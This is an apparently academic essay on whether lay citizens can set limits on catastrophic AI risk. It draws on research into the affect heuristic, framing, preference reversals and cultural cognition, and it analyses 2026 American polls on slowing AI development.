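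Suppose a member of a citizens' panel hears that an AI system would cure most cancers but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The risk horrifies her. Because she dislikes the system, she begins to doubt that it would cure anything, and she votes against it. The government records that she refused a 1% risk of extinction in return for curing most cancers, but she thought she was refusing that risk in return for almost nothing, as anyone would. Another member, whose wife has cancer, is so hopeful about the cure that he stops believing in the risk and votes in favour. Neither member has weighed a great benefit against a great danger, so their opposite votes don't show that they disagree about how much risk a cure is worth.

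The affect heuristic raises a strong objection to the argument for lay competence. AI is hard to weigh because both its benefits and its dangers may be enormous. A public that used the heuristic would underestimate one of them and so avoid the choice it had been asked to make.

One reply is that correlations across topics don't show how an individual reasons. That is a good answer to the figure of −0.52 from Germany, but not to the experiments with passages, in which people changed their judgments of benefit after reading only about risk. A better reply to the experiments is that most individual responses did not follow the whole predicted sequence, so the heuristic is a tendency that many people often escape. This is only partly reassuring for catastrophic AI risk. Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely on feeling most when a judgment is complex or their mental resources are limited,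 and few judgments are more complex than this one. The experiments also used technologies that people had lived with for decades, so their results may not carry over to AI.

There is good evidence that some experts do the same thing. Slovic and other researchers asked members of the British Toxicological Society to quickly rate 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then asked how risky it would be to take in a tiny amount of each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At such doses the chemicals should all have seemed about equally safe. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated as bad.

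The evidence about AI experts is less direct. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 statements about AI. The experts rated the developments as less risky and more useful than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. This could be because they liked AI more, because they understood it better, or because they were thinking of the tools they use at work.

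If experts use the affect heuristic too, that is a reason not to leave the decision to them, but it doesn't make laypeople any better at judging the risk. So this reply supports the second premise, that technical training gives no special authority over the moral choice, but not the third, that lay judgments respond to what matters.

A more ambitious reply is that feelings are part of good moral judgment. The philosopher Sabine Roeser has argued that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice the moral side of a risk. Finucane and colleagues mention the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on people with certain kinds of brain damage, whose thoughts about the future no longer carry good or bad feelings. These patients make worse decisions, so a panel without feelings would probably not decide better.

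This reply succeeds for some judgments. A father's horror at his children dying along with everyone else is a response to how bad that would be, and he is right to let it influence how much risk he accepts. But it isn't evidence about whether a laboratory will find a cure for cancer. Similarly, a woman's indignation that nobody asked her gives her a reason to reject the gamble, but no reason to think its benefits are smaller. Heather Douglas's rule that values can't stand in for evidence applies to laypeople too.

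On Damasio's account, people acquire the feelings that guide their decisions over a lifetime of learning. A driver who has skidded on ice, for example, has learned something from his fear. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and people's feelings about AI come from chatbots, films, worries about their jobs and opinions of the men who run the companies. In the German survey, people who reported more familiarity with AI saw less risk in it and more benefit. Their experience may well show whether AI can help with paperwork. But neither years of using a helpful chatbot nor losing a job to one is good evidence about whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves. So people can reasonably trust their feelings about extinction, which draw on what they know of death and loss, much more than their feelings about AI.

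The most useful reply is that the argument for lay competence does not require laypeople to estimate the risks. The students in Oregon had to rate the danger of nuclear power themselves, and they used whatever they had, including their feelings. Under the fourth premise, laypeople would get risk estimates from experts, which works well for the county road. A councillor who hates fast cars still has the engineers' figure of two extra deaths a year, and she would find it hard to persuade herself that the true figure was ten.

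Experts disagree so widely about AI that a layperson has much more freedom to believe what suits her feelings about it. If she dislikes AI, she can believe Irving's 50% chance of death and dismiss Bostrom's hopes for much longer lives as fantasy. If she likes it, she can agree with Abbass that the percentages are unscientific and still expect the longer lives. Either way, she can name a well-qualified person who shares each of her beliefs. The affect heuristic then influences her choice of experts instead of her own estimate, and it may be harder to notice because she seems to be following the evidence.

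The panel's organizers can partly solve this problem by asking members to assume, when they vote, that the cures will come and that the risk is 1%, whatever they privately believe. Afterwards, the organizers can ask each member what she was assuming when she voted. If she had stopped believing in the cures, she can vote again. If she grants the cures and still refuses, she has made the trade-off, and her horror at the 1% is no reason to discount her vote.

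## Constructed preferences and unstable answers about acceptable AI risk

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so the way the question is asked shapes the answer. A panel member who accepts that an AI system would bring the cures and carry the 1% risk, and still refuses it, might have accepted the same system if the organisers had described the risk as a 99% chance that everyone survives, or had asked her to name a limit instead of voting. If people's limits on AI risk are constructed preferences, the limits a government collects reflect both what people value and how it asked them.

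The best-known demonstration that wording matters comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1981 they asked students to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read that the certain programme would let 400 people die, which is the same result, and only 22% chose it.

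### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Changing how people give their answer can affect it as much as changing the wording of the question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students six pairs of bets. This was one pair.

| Bet | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
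| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

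Suppose a student picks the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $6. If she is willing to trade on her choice and to buy and sell at those prices, a trader can take her money. She starts with the long shot and swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers. She then sells the safe bet to the trader for $3.90 and buys back the long shot for $6. She now has the bet she started with and $2.10 less, and the trader can repeat the process.

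The usual explanation is that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is in dollars, so the student starts from the $16 prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. When she chooses between the bets, the other bet's 99% chance of winning stands out. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals happen because people overprice the long shot.

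Economists had good reason to be suspicious, since much of their theory assumes that people's preferences don't depend on how they are asked about them. David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in 1979 that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They paid people according to their answers and controlled for other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found them among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

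A regulator could face the same problem with AI. Suppose system A would cure a rare disease and has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, while system B would cure most cancers and has a one in 100,000 chance. A citizen asked which to release may focus mainly on the danger and choose A. If she is asked instead for the highest risk she would accept from each, she may focus mainly on the benefits and accept one in 10,000 for B but only one in ten million for A. Under these limits, the regulator should release B and block A, even though she chose A over B.

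### Whether there is a value to find

In the 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Fischhoff described two opposite views of what happens when a researcher asks people what they want. In one, people hold articulated values, so they already have an answer to almost any question and a careful interviewer only has to avoid distorting it. In the other, people hold a few basic values and have to work out what those imply for each new question. Fischhoff thought the truth often lies in between, with people knowing their minds on some matters and having to work out their answers on others.

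If people already have a view on how much AI risk is acceptable, inconsistent answers show that at least one question was badly written and needs rewriting. But if they work out their answers on the spot, even a clear question may produce an answer that they would abandon after another ten minutes' thought. The interviewer would then have to help them think, and might end up doing some of the thinking for them.

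According to Fischhoff, people are more likely to have articulated values if the issue is familiar, they have lived through the consequences, those consequences are few and certain, and the question comes in a form they have met before. A commuter's view about four minutes of her morning meets most of these conditions, while a view about how high the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe may be meets almost none, though AI is now publicly discussed and its consequences would certainly matter to the people answering. So most people probably have basic values about AI catastrophe, such as not wanting their children to die or strangers to gamble with their lives, but have never worked out what number these values imply.

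### Birds in oil ponds

People who work out an answer from basic values may not take quantities into account. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

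People gave nearly the same answer even when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. One explanation is that they pictured a single exhausted, oil-covered bird and named an amount that reflected how the image made them feel. Another is that they named a sum that seemed decent to give to a good cause. Exxon, which faced large claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research and had an interest in showing that such surveys don't work. Richard Carson, an economist who defends the surveys, later reviewed other studies and found that most did detect some response to scale. But a study can detect a response even when people's answers are far from a consistent price per bird, as they would be if people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $160 for 200,000.

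The problem also affects small risks to people's own lives. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay for greater safety, and found that the amounts typically rose much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk. According to economic theory, someone who would pay $50 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying should pay nearly $500 to remove a one in 10,000 chance.

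People setting a risk threshold for AI could neglect the size of the harm as well as its probability. They might give the same limit for an accident that kills ten million people and one that kills everyone. A regulator who adopted a limit of one in a million for both would be treating the death of everyone as no worse than the death of one in every 800 people.

### Thinking about what extinction would end

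Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge the size of the largest harm, human extinction. They used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

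Somebody who counts only deaths should think the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction, because it kills four times as many people. Somebody who cares a great deal about later generations should think the step to extinction is worse, since humanity could recover from losing 80%. In the control condition of an experiment by Schubert and colleagues, about 23% of participants thought the step to extinction was worse. Other participants judged a modified case.

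| What participants considered | Share who thought the final step to extinction was worse |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 23% |
| The same case, with a reminder to think about long-term consequences | 40% |
| A catastrophe that sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| The same case, where survivors would go on to build a utopia | 77% |

The table mixes two kinds of change, so these large shifts don't necessarily show that people have no view about extinction, as a sceptic could claim. Sterilisation and utopia are different outcomes, and a person with settled values could judge them differently. Only the reminder leaves the outcomes the same and draws attention to something they already implied. It moved the figure by about 17 percentage points, which suggests that many people had not thought about the long term until someone mentioned it.

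It is hard to call that a distortion. If a woman agrees to sell her house and then changes her mind when her brother reminds her that their mother lives in it, her second answer is better informed than her first. Even among those who received the reminder, about 60% still thought that the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead was worse. They may have considered the long term and decided that deaths matter more. A survey designer still has to decide whether to include the reminder. Leaving it out favours one answer, while including it emphasises one consideration over all the others that respondents might have forgotten.

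Headlines can have a similar effect on how much people worry about AI. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, by the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried respondents much more throughout the experiments.

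A few headlines were enough to change how worried people were about extinction, but the order of their worries stayed the same. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which combines a belief about how likely something is with a judgment of how bad it would be. Someone who reads that prominent scientists fear extinction may reasonably think extinction more likely than before, so the experiments don't show that headlines change anyone's values. Still, a poll taken after a week of alarming news would probably record more concern than one taken before it.

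### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

September 2026 was a month of alarming news. A researcher had left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei had called on the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down, as Landymore recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Five polls followed within about two weeks. Public First, a London firm, ran one for Politico, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes. The Reuters/Ipsos poll with its 55% for a slowdown also included a question about international competition, according to The Straits Times. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. The others are Quinnipiac University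 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | The pace of AI development | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
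| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | More important for the US to ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
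| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | Which of four options comes closest to what AI companies should do | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

The share of people who want to halt AI development looks least stable. It was 48% when the only alternative was to continue, and 30% when people could also choose to slow down. This is roughly what one would expect if many people want AI to go more slowly and pick the closest available answer. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote the figure that suits them.

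Other differences between the polls could account for part of the 18-point gap, however. "Pause" sounds more temporary than "stop", and Politico's version gave a reason for each side. The firms also recruited people differently, and the news changed between the middle and the end of the month. To isolate the effect of the extra option, a pollster would have to randomly assign people from one sample to versions of the question with and without it.

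The direction of opinion was the same in every poll, with more people wanting AI to go more slowly than wanting it to go at its present speed or faster. This was also true in 2023, when Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72% of 1,001 voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In 2026, the share who thought AI was moving too slowly was again 8%. The direction is the same within each party, though less strongly among Republicans, 54% of whom told AP-NORC that development was too quick, compared with 76% of Democrats.

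Someone who already thinks the companies are reckless could take comfort in this, but the answers in the table don't show how much risk people would accept. A person who wants AI to slow down might accept a one in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe or refuse one in a billion.

### Adding China to the question

American politicians who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would take the lead, so pollsters have tried to include that tradeoff in their questions. Almost everybody supports US leadership in AI when the question mentions no tradeoff. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked 2,000 Americans whether they shared the government's view that AI is a competition the country must win, and described the result as "a resounding yes". When the question sets leadership against safety, most people choose safety. Fox News' *Voters say go slow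 on AI development* reported that, in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters supported stricter regulation in April 2026, even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead to China.

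The same person can hold all these views, since someone can think that leadership matters a great deal and that safety matters more. The AP-NORC poll supports that reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The Reuters/Ipsos and Fox questions are weaker evidence than their large majorities suggest, because they offer "safely and responsibly" or "careful" against "ahead" or "rapid", and few people would want to tell an interviewer that they oppose responsible development.

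America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, came closer to testing the effect of mentioning China because it asked the same people twice. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points, while half still wanted limits. This is decent evidence that reminding people of a rival changes some minds, and it shows roughly how many. But the poll apparently had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and people who have just been told about a threat can guess what answer the interviewer expects.

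As with the reminder about the long term, the people who changed their answers may have been consistent. If China would build the same dangerous system a year later, an American slowdown would add less safety than it seems to, and a voter who realises this has a reason to want it less. The 14-point shift could come from people who applied a settled view to a new fact, or from people with no settled view who agreed with the last thing they heard. One follow-up question isn't enough to distinguish the two groups. The pollsters could learn more by next reminding everyone of the danger of a race and counting how many moved back.

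### How many people fear extinction

Polls about the danger itself seem to disagree even more. In the summer of 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a Politico poll that September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

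A person with one fixed belief could give all three answers. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, she would deny that extinction is likely, could fairly call the risk moderate, and would have good reason to be concerned. So the gap between 27% and 73% does not by itself show that people's beliefs are unstable, because "likely", "moderate risk" and "concerned" are different standards. The questions as reported also gave no time frame. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults separately about extinction from AI within 10 years and within 50, and a person could sensibly give quite different answers to those.

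Poll results also depend on how the answers are labeled. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters from early 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Fox's results include no "somewhat", so mildly worried voters had to choose between the two sides. An editor could report the share of Americans who are seriously worried as 38%, 52% or 73%, depending on the poll and labels chosen.

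Similarly worded questions get similar answers. In 2023 Axios reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten human existence. Three years later, Quinnipiac found 73% on a similar question about concern. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) gives a somewhat lower figure for the belief that AI could threaten civilisation. Americans saw a great deal of AI over those three years, so either the belief is fairly steady or the same people agree whenever a question says "could".

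In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two. Those answers are hard to reconcile if the voters sincerely expected AI to end humanity. Some may have been expressing dislike of AI and would not have bet money on extinction, which would fit Fischhoff's warning that surveys collect fragments of opinion. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it. When Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, talked to the Associated Press about machines turning on people, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry about AI was losing his job, which a government could perhaps do something about.

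Organisations with a stake in the answer paid for some of the most quoted surveys. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, also commissioned a 2025 survey of American adults. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of them thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if it was developed without proper safeguards, where "likely" meant a chance of 61% or more. The question usefully attaches a number to "likely", but it asks people to imagine that the safeguards are missing. Someone who expects companies to install them could still give a high figure, so the result can't be compared with Jain's 27% as a measure of the same fear.

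AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that the same majority prefers binding oversight across every framing in its survey, and that 86% support a guaranteed off switch. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI, so it has an interest in the finding. A majority that holds across several framings is better evidence than one found with a single framing, but the institute chose the framings. The off switch is also popular partly because the question, judging by the headline figure, mentions no drawbacks. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for independent safety standards is more informative, because respondents were first told that standards might slow development.

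### A number that would depend on the answer card

None of these polls reports the highest chance of an AI catastrophe that people would accept, and a representative national survey that asks for it is hard to find. Most people don't already have a probability in mind, so in such a survey they would probably look to the answer options for help.

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that the options in a survey question can change people's answers. They asked Germans how many hours of television they watched a day. When the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% said that they watched more than two and a half. When the scale started at "up to two and a half hours" and went higher, 38% did. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was normal and placed themselves around it, even though they could draw on their own experience of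 watching television. Nobody has comparable experience to draw on when asked what yearly risk of extinction is acceptable.

Suppose a pollster asks two similar groups of 100 people for the highest yearly chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, and gives each group a different answer card.

| Position on the card | Card 1 | Card 2 | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
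| Second | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 |
| Third | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 20 |
| Fourth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 35 |
| Bottom | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 20 |

Both groups want to be strict without seeming fanatical, so most people choose an option near the bottom of their card. The median person in each group chooses the fourth option, which puts the public's limit at one in 10,000 according to the first card and one in a billion according to the second. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 only because the cards list different options. Russell's benchmark of one in 100 million would be 10,000 times stricter than the public wants according to the first card, and ten times too lax according to the second.

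Real people would not all choose an answer by its position on the card. Someone with firm views might cross out the options and write "zero", and someone who knows about reactor safety might look for a familiar number. An open question would avoid the influence of the listed options, but people would then choose round numbers, and might favor "one in a million" because it is a common phrase. The unit would matter too, because a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing everyone is also an average of eight million deaths a year. A person might accept "99.9% safe" but be appalled by eight million deaths, without noticing that both describe the same risk.

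### Whether unstable numbers mean that people have no values

Evidence from other subjects suggests that people can have consistent preferences even when the numbers they give are unstable, so unstable answers about acceptable AI risk don't show that there is no public judgment to consult. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that price for products such as wine and a cordless keyboard, and then state the most they would pay. Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, more than three times the $16 offered by those with the lowest fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary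 one.

Something similar happens with punishment. Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein (1998) gave 899 jury-eligible people in Texas descriptions of companies whose products had injured someone. When they answered on a scale with a few labelled points, people from very different backgrounds largely agreed about how outrageous each company's behaviour was and how severely a court should punish it. The sums they named in damages varied widely. These people had views about corporate negligence but no reliable way to turn them into dollars.

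A limit on AI risk is likely to work the same way. People might give any number between one in 10,000 and one in a billion, depending on the card, and still agree on either card that the limit should be stricter for AI than for a chemical plant. They might also agree that it should be stricter if nobody consulted the people at risk. The third premise requires judgments of this kind, and it doesn't require laypeople to have a probability in mind. A researcher could test this by using both cards for several hazards and checking whether the order of the limits stays the same.

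The sceptic has a good reply, because a preference reversal is itself an unstable ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students preferred the safe bet by one method and the long shot by another, so a defender can't say that only the numbers people give are unstable. But the two bets had been chosen to be almost equally good, worth $3.95 and $3.94 on average, and a small influence can change a choice between near equals. We would not expect the method to matter if the long shot paid $16 once in a thousand tries. Rankings seem to be reliable only when the options are far apart in value.

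Ariely and colleagues' result also shows that consistent answers can be misleading. They called the pattern coherent arbitrariness because people's later answers were sensible relative to an arbitrary starting point. A citizen who hears one in a million early in a session might allow a chemical plant ten times more risk than AI and a road scheme a hundred times more, and her answers would look carefully considered. But they could all have been 1,000 times higher if the interviewer had started with a higher number. Her answers would therefore be poor evidence of how much risk she would accept from any of these hazards, even though they would be good evidence of how she compares them.

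Principles are probably more stable than numerical answers or close rankings, though pollsters have tested them less. Someone who rejects any gamble that people have not agreed to does not need to name a probability, and changing the response card would not affect her view. But she might change her mind if reminded that AI could help cancer patients. In that case, she might be abandoning a principle she had never really held, or discovering that it had always had an exception. An interviewer would have to ask her which and give her time to think, which a telephone poll does not allow.

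## Whether technical misunderstanding distorts lay value judgments

Two people who dread extinction equally may give very different answers when asked how much AI risk they would accept in return for its benefits, because one thinks engineers could always shut down a dangerous system and the other does not. Each answer therefore combines a value judgment with a technical belief that may be false.

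The fourth premise is that laypeople can judge acceptable risk once someone tells them the facts they need. This depends on separability, which means that a researcher can elicit a person's values about a risk separately from their factual beliefs about it. If separability fails, the interviewer can't keep the rest of the answer after correcting the mistake about off switches.

### The beliefs behind an answer

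To judge the new speed limit, a commuter mainly needs to know how much time it will save and how many deaths it will cause. Someone judging a gamble on AI needs some idea of at least four things: how likely a catastrophe is, whether people could switch off a system that had gone wrong, how large the benefits would be, and whether another company or country would build the system if this one refused.

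These are all matters of fact or prediction, not value judgments, although experts dispute all of them. Her values come in when she weighs how bad a catastrophe would be against how good the benefits would be.

### How a mistake changes the limit

Suppose she judges the gamble by comparing its expected loss with its expected benefit. Let *p* be the chance that an AI system escapes human control, *L* how bad she thinks the result would be, and *B* how good she thinks the benefits would be if all went well. She accepts the gamble when

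p × L ≤ (1 − p) × B.

The right-hand side is B − pB. Adding pB to both sides gives p × (B + L) ≤ B, so the highest chance she will accept is

B / (B + L).

If she thinks the catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as the benefits would be good, her limit is 1 in 1,000. Suppose she has read that AI will cure most cancers within five years, but it will really do only about a tenth as much good. She uses 10B in the calculation instead of B, and her limit becomes 10 / (10 + 999), or about 1 in 101. Her values have not changed, but a regulator that adopted her new limit could approve a gamble whose expected loss, given her values and the true facts, was ten times its expected benefit.

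Mistakes about the other facts can have the same effect. This table covers a case where the facts are that nobody can switch off a system once it escapes and that no rival would build one.

| What she believes | Benefit in her sum | Loss in her sum | Highest chance she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The benefits are ten times their real size | 10 | 999 | 1 in 101 |
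| Engineers would switch off nine in ten escaped systems before they did any harm | 1 | 99.9 | 1 in 101 |
| If her country refused, there would be a nine in ten chance that a rival built an equally dangerous system and kept the benefits | 1 | 99.9 | 1 in 101 |
| All three of these mistakes | 10 | 9.99 | 1 in 2 |
| The benefits are a tenth of their real size | 0.1 | 999 | 1 in 9,991 |

Her belief about off switches reduces the loss because she expects only one escape in ten to end in catastrophe. Her belief about a rival reduces it because she thinks refusing would remove only a tenth of the danger. But if the rival would share the benefits with everyone, that belief would not change her limit, because the gamble would be equally good or bad whoever took it.

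A regulator who received the answer "1 in 101" could not tell whether the respondent had made a mistake, or which one. Someone with no false beliefs who thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefits would be good gives the same answer. The effects of mistakes in the same direction multiply, so someone whose values imply a limit of 1 in 1,000 could end up accepting a 1 in 2 chance of catastrophe.

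A person's belief about the chance of catastrophe does not affect the highest chance she would accept. If she wrongly thinks an escape almost impossible, she may approve a release that she ought to refuse, but her limit stays the same. So a government worried about public ignorance of the odds would learn more by asking people for their limit than by asking whether a company should go ahead. The polls of September 2026 mostly asked whether AI should slow down, and a person's answer to that depends on how dangerous she thinks AI is now.

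How much a mistake matters also depends on the actual chance of an escape. A single tenfold mistake about the benefits changes her decision only if that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 101. If it is 1 in 10,000, she accepts the gamble with or without the mistake, and if it is 10%, as some insiders think, she refuses either way. With all three mistakes, she would accept even a 10% chance.

The formula is only one way of deciding. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify more than a one in a million chance of extinction won't raise that limit if she overrates the benefits. But if an interviewer asks what chance of a system escaping she would accept, and she wrongly believes engineers nearly always recapture escaped systems, she too will give a laxer limit than she means to.

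### Sunstein and Kahan on whether public fears are mistakes

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that factual errors explain much of what the public thinks about risk. People judge dangers with mental shortcuts, so they fear some things that are hardly dangerous and overlook others that are. On this view, a government that follows public opinion about a risk often acts on a mistake.

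A town might vote to keep out a phone mast because residents wrongly believe it would give them cancer. Their vote wouldn't show how much cancer risk they would accept for a better signal, and blocking the mast would deny them that signal without reducing their cancer risk. Because of mistakes like this, Sunstein wanted to shift power over risk regulation to expert agencies that would be insulated from politics and rely on cost-benefit analysis.

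In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied that Sunstein's picture of laypeople leaves out culture. Slovic had done much of the research on dread and unknown risk. Kahan and his colleagues called Sunstein's layperson an "irrational weigher" and proposed instead a "cultural evaluator", who forms beliefs about danger that fit her idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition.

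One reason to believe them is that people's factual beliefs cluster. If people disagreed about technical questions only because they lacked information, their beliefs would vary randomly or with their education. Kahan and Braman point out in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* that Americans' beliefs do neither. Someone who thinks that gun control doesn't reduce violence is also likely to think that global warming is no serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health, although none of these claims is evidence for the others.

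Kahan and his co-authors sort people's worldviews along two scales taken from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One runs from individualists, who want people to provide for themselves with little interference, to communitarians, who put collective needs first. The other runs from hierarchists, who favour settled ranks and roles, to egalitarians. Individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers because admitting them would invite regulation of business, while egalitarians tend to believe in them because they already suspect business of causing inequality.

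Kahan and Braman describe several ways in which values can shape a sincere person's beliefs about danger. People find it uncomfortable to believe that something they admire does harm. Their values also shape their feelings about an activity, which affect how dangerous it seems. Most importantly, hardly anyone can check a technical claim personally, so people rely on those they trust, who usually share their values and whose own beliefs were shaped in the same way.

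Kahan later ran an experiment to test whether better reasoning would solve the problem. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the experiment back to the quarrel with Sunstein. Participants read the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective if you compare 223 with 107, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Most participants got this wrong, though those who were good with numbers did better.

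Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labeled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. When the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, liberals who were good with numbers usually found it, while conservatives who were good with numbers did no better than other conservatives. When the correct answer was that crime had risen, the pattern was roughly reversed. People seem to have used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was one they disliked. Kahan and other colleagues similarly found that people with more scientific knowledge were further apart in their views on climate change.

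### What each side gets right

Kahan and colleagues concluded that the fears Sunstein calls irrational express cultural values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis would detach the law from ordinary people's ideas of a good society. They acknowledged a drawback of their own view, suggesting that the best defence of Sunstein's plan might be that it protects the law from a divisive and illiberal politics in which each group tries to have its own worldview endorsed.

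Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's capacity to think things through, and so does not compete with his explanation. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade experts' assessments as well as the public's, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public believes.

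Sunstein seems right that a belief can come from a value without being a value itself. The townspeople may have distrusted the mast because they dislike big companies, but they voted against it to avoid cancer. If they were convinced it was harmless, many would presumably drop their objection. Kahan and Braman themselves accept that such questions have true answers and that citizens can come to see them. A government has no duty to act on a false belief out of respect for the values that produced it.

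Kahan and Slovic are right that an objection may remain after the false belief is corrected. Some residents will still resent that the company chose the site without asking them. That objection rests on a value, which a cancer study can't settle, and an expert agency that treated the whole protest as a mistake would miss it.

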